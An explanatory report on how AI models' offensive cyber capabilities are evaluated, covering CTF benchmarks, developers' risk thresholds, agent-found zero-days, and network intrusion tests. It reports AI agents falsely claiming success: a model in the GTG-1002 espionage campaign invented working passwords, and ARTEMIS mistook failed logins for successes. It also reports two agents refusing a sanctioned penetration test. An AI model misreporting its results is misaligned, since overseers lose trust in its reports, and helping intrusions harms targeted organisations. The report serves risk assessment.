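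Comparing models from different companies requires an outside tester with its own set of challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested a range of leading models on 95 CTF challenges since 2023, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*. In 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on its cyber evaluations as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first released only to selected partners.

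### What a CTF score leaves out

CTF players know that there is a flaw to find. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security testing firm Include Security, contrasts this with a penetration test, an authorised attack on a real system to find its weaknesses. Penetration testers search a vast system for whichever parts are broken, and may spend a long time on parts that aren't. CTF challenges usually involve small, self-contained programs.

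Finding the flag also confirms that the attack worked. A penetration tester who reaches a customer list without logging in may have found a serious vulnerability or a list that the company publishes on purpose, and needs to know the business to tell which. A model that reports a hundred flaws, ninety of them imaginary, would be much less useful to an attacker than its CTF score implies, because outside a CTF there is no flag to confirm which flaws are real.

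OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists further limits of CTFs. They test technical skills in isolation and attack paths scripted in advance. They leave out other parts of a campaign, such as deceiving employees, behaving inconspicuously and adapting when defenders respond. Nobody monitors a CTF for intrusions, so a model can try every route without hiding its activity. In a real network, the model also has to pick out what matters from many irrelevant machines and old files. Cyber ranges include some of these conditions, though OpenAI concedes that its own had no active defenders and less clutter than a real network.

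Most of these gaps make CTFs easier than real attacks, but some professional challenges are harder than anything a typical criminal attempts. The hardest task in Cybench took the fastest human team more than a day and required several subtle insights into cryptography. Google DeepMind's cyber autonomy level concerns automated attacks on weakly defended organisations, where exploiting a well-known, unpatched flaw may be enough. A model could plausibly reach that level with a mediocre score on professional CTFs.

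How well capture-the-flag scores fit the other thresholds varies just as much. OpenAI's 2023 definition of High included building exploits for hardened targets without human help, and a hard exploitation challenge is at least a small version of that. The Medium level was about making human attackers faster, which a test with no human in it can't measure. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cyber and reported how the model did on 172 challenges when it worked by itself, but a model that solves almost nothing alone might still save an experienced intruder hours of work. Such tests also can't measure Google's enablement level, which depends on what an amateur can do with a model's guidance.

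### The argument that these tests miss real-world risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues more broadly that benchmarks cover only part of an ordinary risk assessment, which considers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and helps to estimate how often it will happen, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It does not show whether attackers would adopt the model or how much damage they would do with it.

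According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, attackers' adoption of a model depends on whether it cuts costs, lets them hit many more victims at once, needs little expertise and avoids existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets people attack who could not before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. A separate industry count fell suddenly that year, after a service that gave away free internet domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing.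 If so, a test of how well a model writes phishing emails would have measured a real ability that had little effect on the amount of phishing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own evaluation to show how a score can mislead. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased prompts of the sort an attacker might send to a chatbot during a working day, such as how to search a computer's memory for passwords. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of these requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. They judged the risk to be only moderate, though the figures alone might cause alarm, because this kind of help speeds up techniques that attackers already know, still requires some expertise and does not let anyone attack on a much larger scale.

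The phishing evidence is a weaker argument against setting thresholds early than it seems. The number of reported attacks can stay flat while the attacks become cheaper or more convincing, and criminals may take a few years to adopt a new tool, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. A company that waited for recorded attacks to rise would also find out only after the harm had begun.

Their argument does show that even with a perfect test of whether a model can build exploits for hardened targets, a company would still need to know how many attackers lack that skill, how many of them would use the model and what they would attack. It has to answer those questions when it decides where to put the threshold. A CTF score can help to show whether a model has reached a threshold, but it contributes almost nothing to showing that the threshold is in the right place.

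Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so it makes sense to track many of them and treat rising scores as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study. That is a fair point about research priorities, but it gives an AI developer little reason to stop testing its own models with automated tests that take little effort to run.

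A stronger defence of CTFs is that low scores can rule out dangerous abilities. A model that fails simple exploitation challenges, despite good tools and a dozen attempts, very probably lacks any dangerous ability that requires exploitation skills. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional challenges and 19% of those meant for high-school students. Those scores were enough to conclude, without a realistic simulation, that it could not independently break into a fully updated phone. OpenAI reasoned this way in April 2025, when it cited insufficient success on professional CTFs as one reason for placing o3 and o4-mini below High.

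This reasoning fails if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Earlier researchers had recorded low scores on a set of high-school challenges and concluded that models had little ability to exploit flaws. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) retested those challenges and found that simply prompting the model to plan, and then to alternate between reasoning and acting, solved many of them within one or two turns. The earlier scores therefore reflected the testers' set-up as much as the models' ability. The 2024 Cybench scores may also be too low, because the scaffold kept only the model's last three steps in memory.

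A low score also rules out only the dangers that depend on the skills tested, so it is not evidence that a model can't deceive employees, for example. Scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, a score of 27% was decent evidence that OpenAI's best model could not reliably solve professional exploitation problems, but three months later that model was no longer OpenAI's best.

### What the rise from 27% to 76% could show about High

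OpenAI's November card defined High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The past incidents OpenAI examined that had caused severe harm in either way had each required three skills, and CTFs mostly measure part of one of them, finding advanced exploits. The other two are carrying an attack through from start to finish and consistency.

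OpenAI therefore treated excellent results on its CTFs, its cyber range and a test on real web applications as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Under this rule, even a perfect CTF score could not place a model at High by itself, though a poor score could keep it below. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on the CTFs, which OpenAI judged to be strong but below its mark for "potentially High" ability. OpenAI did not publish that mark, so outsiders could not check how close the model had come or whether the mark was sensible.

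The scoring method also hides a model's consistency, which OpenAI considered essential. If every challenge were equally hard, a model would need to succeed on only about 11% of attempts to get a pass@12 score of 76%, and on less than 3% to get GPT-5's score of 27%. If the model instead solved 76% of the challenges every time and the rest never, its success rate per attempt would be 76%. The published score of 76% is therefore compatible with any success rate between 11% and 76%. The difference matters to a defended company, because an intruder who succeeds only one time in nine would probably set off many alarms. OpenAI did measure single attempts on its web application test, and decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not consistent enough for High.

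OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the scores rose mainly because the models could work for long periods, which makes it possible to attack by brute force, trying one possibility after another. "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily," he said (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). If he was right, the rise was weak evidence that the models could breach hardened targets, which are defended almost by definition. It was better evidence of a threat to the many organisations where nobody monitors for attacks, which OpenAI's wording for High doesn't cover but Google's autonomy level clearly does.

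The rise in scores did weaken one argument for safety. While models failed most professional challenges, OpenAI could cite those failures and needed no further evidence. Once the score reached 76%, it could no longer claim that its best model was bad at exploitation, and it had to rely on harder tests and on judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached much the same conclusion in November. It advised against classifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High, but recommended harder cyber evaluations and faster investment in safeguards. By December the company was planning as though each new model might reach High, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

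## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws

OpenAI's 2023 definition of High described building high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, and CTF challenges test only a small part of that. From late 2024, researchers also tested AI agents on real software, and several announced that an agent had found a zero-day. Such an announcement can describe anything from a correct guess about a line of code to a working attack on a web browser.

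### From a flaw to a valuable exploit

A model might locate a flaw in a photo viewer by reading its code and noticing that it uses the width stated in an image file without checking it. The model may be wrong about the flaw, but it proves the flaw if it makes a photograph that crashes the program.

A working exploit is an input, such as a photograph, that makes the program carry out the attacker's instructions. Writing one is usually much harder than causing a crash, because the attacker has to control exactly what goes wrong in the computer's memory, and modern systems randomize where data sits in memory and take other precautions to prevent that. Well-defended products such as phones and browsers are harder still to exploit. Their makers have already removed the easy flaws and isolated their parts from one another, so an attacker may need to combine several flaws. Such exploits are valuable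 because few people can write them.

Some of these differences are easy to miss because security researchers use "proof of concept" both for a file that merely crashes a program and for a rough but working exploit. OpenAI's 2023 definition required proofs of concept of high-value exploits, so a crash alone would not have met it.

| Wording | What a model must do with flaws |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium (2023) | Speed up attackers' work, such as turning a known exploit into an attack; no discovery needed |
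| OpenAI, High (2023) | Find and exploit flaws in hardened targets alone (or carry out a whole operation) |
| OpenAI, High (December 2025) | Build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems (or help with complex, stealthy intrusions) |
| OpenAI, Critical (2026) | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems alone (among other routes) |
| Google, both levels (2024) | Nothing specific; well-known flaws might be enough |
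| Anthropic, "Cyber Operations" (October 2024) | Discover new chains of zero-day exploits, as one example; no threshold |

Finding a flaw, or proving it exists by causing a crash, is not enough to meet any of these thresholds as worded. Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 is about those two abilities.

### Finding flaws and proving them

In October 2024 an agent called Big Sleep found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google DeepMind had developed the agent with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. (A memory flaw lets a program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch.)

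The team narrowed the search considerably by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, discarding the trivial ones and asking the agent to look for related problems that the developers had missed. The agent then worked by itself. When its first test failed, it adapted the test and eventually crashed the program. It did not write an exploit, though the team thought one was probably possible. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release.

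SQLite was a fairly hard target because its developers and others had tested it for years by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The team failed to rediscover the flaw with a fuzzer in 150 hours of processor time. However, earlier fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the usual set-up left out the relevant component. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep. The team reported a single success and did not report a false-alarm rate.

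Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, and Google Cloud believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit one. But Google's *A summer of security* reports that attackers already knew about the flaw and that the agent followed leads from Google's threat intelligence group. The case is good evidence that an agent can help defenders catch up with attackers, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws humans can't. Google called the flaw critical, although The Hacker News (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, below the critical range, which starts at 9.

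DARPA, the American defence research agency, allowed no human help in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later raised that count to 25 in *SoK*.

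Many of the planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find in order to test patching. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often because the program accepted only inputs in a complicated format that random changes rarely produce. In 15 of those 22 cases, though, the systems had been told which recent code change to examine.

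A team earned points for finding a flaw only by submitting an input that triggered it, which proved the flaw was real. Patches were less reliable. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that 84% of the winner's patches were correct, but only 32% and 23% of those from two other teams. No team had to write an exploit. DARPA's previous competition of this kind, which ended in 2016, included attacks on opponents' programs, but the new one rewarded finding flaws and, especially, fixing them.

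DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task. This is not the cost per flaw, because a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a check of an existing bug report or a bundle of these, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. That total also covered patches and several teams finding the same flaws, so one buyer with one good system might have paid much less. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists later used their systems in a paid search of real software and had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

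A competition between complete systems reveals little about the models inside them. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 1,507 known memory flaws from 188 projects. The agent received the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, including roughly where it was and what caused it. Without human help, it then had to produce an input that crashed the unpatched program but not the patched one, which excluded false reports. CyberGym therefore mainly tests whether a model can prove that a flaw exists after somebody else has located it. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report. GPT-5 had the best score, 22.0%, when it could reason at length before acting, but scored only 7.7% when it could not.

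The same agents also found 34 unknown flaws, some by accident while trying to reproduce known ones and the rest in a deliberate search of 431 projects. An agent that fails four times out of five can still find many new flaws if someone runs it on hundreds of programs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark of 920 flaws that agents must discover, prove and patch, but it doesn't cover exploitation either.

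By December 2025, OpenAI had its own agent, Aardvark, in private testing. Aardvark scans code for flaws and proposes patches, which maintainers can accept or reject. OpenAI said Aardvark had already found new flaws in open-source projects, but did not say how many, how hard they were to find or how many of its reports were false. The announcement is therefore weak evidence about what the underlying model could do.

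### Writing working exploits

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested exploitation directly. Agents attacked 40 web applications with known flaws in a sealed environment, trying to achieve any of eight results, such as logging in as the administrator or copying a secret table from the database. They had no human help, and a program checked whether they had succeeded.

The best set-up, a team of specialised agents with hacking tools, exploited 13% of the flaws within five attempts when given a description of each. A simpler agent, designed for the Cybench challenges, exploited 2.5%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the first version of the benchmark, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Some of the rise may come from flawed scoring, since a later audit found problems with how the first version judged success, and some from differences in the tools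 the models used. But neither is likely to explain most of it.

Every flaw in CVE-Bench had a severity score of at least 9, but a high score doesn't mean that a flaw is hard to exploit. Scores go up when a flaw is easy to exploit, so a critical flaw in a website plug-in may need very little skill. OpenAI called some exploits "high-value" because few people can make them, which is nearly the opposite criterion.

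Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in early 2026 are much better evidence about hardened products. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's code in a sealed environment and a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies then searched different files. Another copy checked the reports and filtered out trivial ones. People chose the software, built this set-up and reviewed the most serious reports before disclosing them, but in almost all cases they took no part in the search itself.

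Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, the last model the company had released to the public, had found about 500. One of the flaws Mythos found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found it in a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

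The models differed even more at exploitation. Opus 4.6 had found a group of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. It tried several hundred times to exploit them and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. These attacked the engine alone, not the complete browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws.

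In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades and took full control of ten fully updated programs, or about one takeover for every sixty of those crashes.

Whether the model could exploit hardened targets alone is less clear. It found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Nobody helped it after the initial request, whereas Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw. However, the defences that normally stop this type of attack did not cover that part of FreeBSD, so the target was less hardened than it seemed.

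On Linux, Mythos Preview chained two to four flaws into a complete takeover in nearly a dozen cases, but these attacks only work for someone who can already run programs on the machine. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of defence prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code.

Browsers provide the strongest evidence, though Anthropic's account of the human role is not entirely clear. Carlini and colleagues credit the model with autonomously writing an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox. They also say that, after the model had built the core of several browser exploits by itself, staff worked with it to make them more severe. One result was a web page that gave an attacker access to the kernel of a visitor's operating system. If the staff's help was essential, the page would not meet OpenAI's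 2023 wording, which ruled out human intervention, but it would fit the December 2025 summary of High rather well, as that summary didn't mention human intervention.

Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it had them at the time. For memory flaws, an automatic tool confirms that a crash is real, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false reports of such flaws in FFmpeg, a video library. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. Contractors who reviewed 198 reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, but this measures how well the model rates severity, not how often it reports flaws that don't exist.

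About eighteen months passed between Big Sleep's first crash in SQLite and these exploits, and most of the progress on exploitation came at the end. In March 2026 Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it published the results for Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues say that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training the model specifically for it. If so, a developer can't avoid the ability just by leaving hacking out of a model's training. By August, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and could not rule out Critical for Astra.

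### Was finding flaws a minor harm?

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the harm came less from identifying "individual vulnerabilities" than from building an exploit and using it. Opus 4.6 is good evidence for this distinction, since it found hundreds of zero-days but could hardly exploit anything by itself. Some flaws are also nearly useless to an attacker. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into an exploit. Restricting a model for finding such flaws would hinder defenders and do little to stop criminals.

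But the argument depends on the word "individual". Suppose that one flaw in a hundred is easy to exploit. Someone who finds one flaw a month will wait about eight years, on average, for an easy one, while someone whose agents find 500 in a few weeks will have about five easy ones. The second person is no better at exploitation, but has enough flaws to ignore the difficult ones.

One person or model can also find a flaw and another can exploit it. Mythos Preview exploited Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, although Mozilla had already fixed them. An attacker with an earlier model could have collected flaws and sold them to specialists, or kept them until a more capable model became available. Such a collection loses value as software makers find and fix the same flaws, but it could stay useful for years against software that people rarely update.

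When a crash is all an attacker needs, there is almost no difference between proving a flaw and using it. The old OpenBSD flaw, for example, lets a stranger crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, which could be enough to take down a company's network.

The main reply is that easier discovery helps defenders first. Defenders can fix a flaw once they understand it, as SQLite's developers did within a day, while attackers usually also have to build an exploit. Defenders can also search their code before they release it, when attackers have nothing to attack. Fuzzing is a good precedent, since it raised similar fears when it first spread. Attackers did use it, but defenders did too, and Google's free fuzzing service has found more than 13,000 flaws in open-source software since 2016, according to Wang and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course eventually,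 but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

The reply holds only if fixes quickly reach the machines that need them. The low share of repaired flaws in April is only weak evidence of a problem, since Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month and checked its most serious reports by hand. Automatic repair is a more worrying bottleneck. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two ordinary AI agents flaws from DARPA's final to fix. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. Reviewing the patches took two weeks of a person's time.

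Even a correct patch creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. Anyone who installs updates late is exposed to such attacks, and faster discovery of flaws means more updates to install.

OpenAI was right about individual flaws, and its reasoning suited the models of 2023, which could not find flaws in bulk. But it wrongly assumed that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them would last. Defenders benefit most while flaws are easy to find but still hard to exploit, and at Anthropic that period ended within a single generation of models. Bulk discovery would therefore have worked better as an early warning than as a trigger for restrictions, but OpenAI's 2023 scale did not provide for such a warning.

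## Carrying out an attack from start to finish

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, which rarely holds what the attacker wants. Several thresholds depend on whether a model can complete the rest of an intrusion by itself. OpenAI's 2023 framework had one criterion for High that a model could meet even if a person supplied the strategy. The equivalent criterion for Critical in OpenAI's 2026 wording requires the model to devise the strategy. Google's cyber autonomy level 1 has easier targets but requires full automation.

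### Why a chain is harder than its links

Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model has one try at each, it completes the attack with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step the probability is 82%, and at 80% it is about 1%. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore make a large difference to how likely a model is to complete the attack.

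If the model can try each step twice, its chance of completing a step rises from 95% to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and its chance of completing all twenty steps rises sharply, to 95%.

In a defended network, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose the model can retry without limit, but each failure has a probability c of ending the attack. If each try succeeds with probability p, the model gets through a step with probability p / (p + c(1 − p)). The last column of the table uses c = 10%.

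| Reliability per try | One try per step | Two tries per step | Unlimited tries, but one failure in ten ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 61% |
| 50% | About one in a million | 0.3% | 15% |

With unlimited tries and no defenders, all three of these models would finish the attack every time. In a test without defenders, a model that makes many mistakes but keeps trying can therefore look as good as one that makes few.

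Real attacks are more complicated than this. A model that lacks the knowledge for a step will fail at it however often it tries, and a model that makes an early mistake about the network may waste all its later steps. But many networks offer more than one route to the same data, so one failed step doesn't necessarily end the attack.

### What expert-written tools add

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, tested whether models could complete such a chain on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They based some of the networks on real breaches, including the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The attacker had to steal important data or take full control of important machines. The networks contained known flaws and common set-up mistakes, and had no defenders.

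In an ordinary set-up, where the model types commands and reads the results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. No other existing system that Singer and colleagues tried did better. In the logs from this set-up, they found that 47% to 90% of what the models did, depending on the model and the network, had nothing to do with the attack. The models also carried out many of the relevant tasks incorrectly, and failing to exploit one machine could keep a model from discovering anything behind it.

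Incalmo, a system built by Singer and colleagues, leaves only the planning to the model. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining higher access rights, searching for information and taking data out. Conventional programs written by experts then carry out the task. Other software records the state of the network and finds possible routes through it, so the model doesn't have to keep track of everything. With this help, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost $15 or less.

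Singer and colleagues generously counted a network as a success if the system captured one valuable asset in at least one of five attempts. By stricter measures, Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and captured every asset on only 9 networks. Sometimes the model stopped after its first capture. On the three networks where it failed completely, it apparently did not account for the fact that a network looks different from the inside and needs a second scan.

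The tools mattered more than the choice of model. With Incalmo's tools, ten models, some small and cheap, each succeeded on 6 to 9 of ten test networks. When Singer and colleagues removed the five ready-made tasks and left only simpler ones, none of the models succeeded on any network. Sonnet 3.5 also failed on all three networks where it had to carry out every task itself. But tools were not enough without a model to direct them. Caldera, an automated attack program with more than 1,000 actions but no language model, did not succeed either.

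Nobody intervened while Incalmo was running, but experts had done much of the hard work beforehand. Under Google's rule, a model's abilities include what foreseeable added software can bring out, which suggests that the whole result should count as the model's ability. This is reasonable for a safety threshold, because Singer and colleagues published the code and an attacker would not have to write their own.

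### Testers and agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested both groups on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. On an emulated network, by contrast, someone has planted the flaws for the attacker to find. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search the university's network for up to ten hours, and gave several AI agents the same task. One was their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks the findings.

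Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, and exploiting a flaw earned more than confirming it. A version of ARTEMIS that combined models from three companies came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. This version submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid. A version that used only GPT-5 also submitted 11, of which six were valid, and outscored half of the professionals.

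The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues emphasise is the cost of the GPT-5 version.

GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench CTF challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler agent, a difference Lin and colleagues put down to chance. On the university network, the simpler agent with GPT-5 came last among the people and agents that found anything. ARTEMIS helped GPT-5 plan and keep going on a large network, though it did not make the model better at solving CTF challenges.

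Incalmo stalled while first exploring the university network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. They ran it with GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues had not tested, but Incalmo had worked with ten other models, so the change of network is the more likely cause. A high success rate on emulated networks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed on large real ones. Two other agents refused to take part. ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals, so whether a model refused depended heavily on the software and instructions around it.

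ARTEMIS's second place in this study doesn't show that it could carry out a complete attack, because participants scored points for finding flaws. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. An intruder who did the same would gain footholds but never reach the data. In one case, ARTEMIS moved on too early and missed a far more serious flaw on the same system.

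ARTEMIS also mistook failed logins for successful ones. In a chain of steps, a false success can set an attack back more than an obvious failure, because the model plans its next steps as if it had access. ARTEMIS also had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen, which better agents may soon handle. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had more difficulty recognising where to look than exploiting what it found.

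The defenders knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time. The study is good evidence that an agent can find serious flaws in a working network, but it can't show whether the agent would have gone unnoticed.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which comes closer to testing a full intrusion. The model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

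AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers tests from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages imply that Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts stopped after about 18 steps, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average, so most of its lead came from the three attempts it finished.

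In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three to six could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial control system range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was not the only company with a model that could do it.

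If the rise from three to six was real, it may have required only a modest improvement in reliability at each step. If we assume for simplicity that the 32 steps are equally difficult and the model gets one try at each, it needs about 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60%. A developer testing single steps could easily overlook a gain of about two percentage points.

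AISI's conditions favoured the model, which started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalised for setting off alarms. But AISI also put it at a disadvantage by stopping each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), as performance was still improving at that limit. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

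AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using shorter tasks that each involve a self-contained system. It times human experts on some tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the others. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. At the newer rate the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

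The faster estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. There is less evidence about the newest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits each of these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on the range. This makes scores comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do. Even a reliable 20-hour horizon on these tasks would not show that a model could finish the 20-hour range, because the tasks don't require it to move across a network.

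### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Attackers were using models in real intrusions well before any model had finished AISI's range. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

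Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which covered every stage from exploring the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploration to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

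The model also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the campaign as "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because the model had to wait for a person to review its findings before it went on. He also said that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that directed the model, as reported in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the model.

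Outsiders had little evidence to check the account against. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack, and said existing tools could do what the company described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with other companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, thought the disclosure valuable but noted that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks the model had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Others suspected that Anthropic was advertising its model's abilities, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

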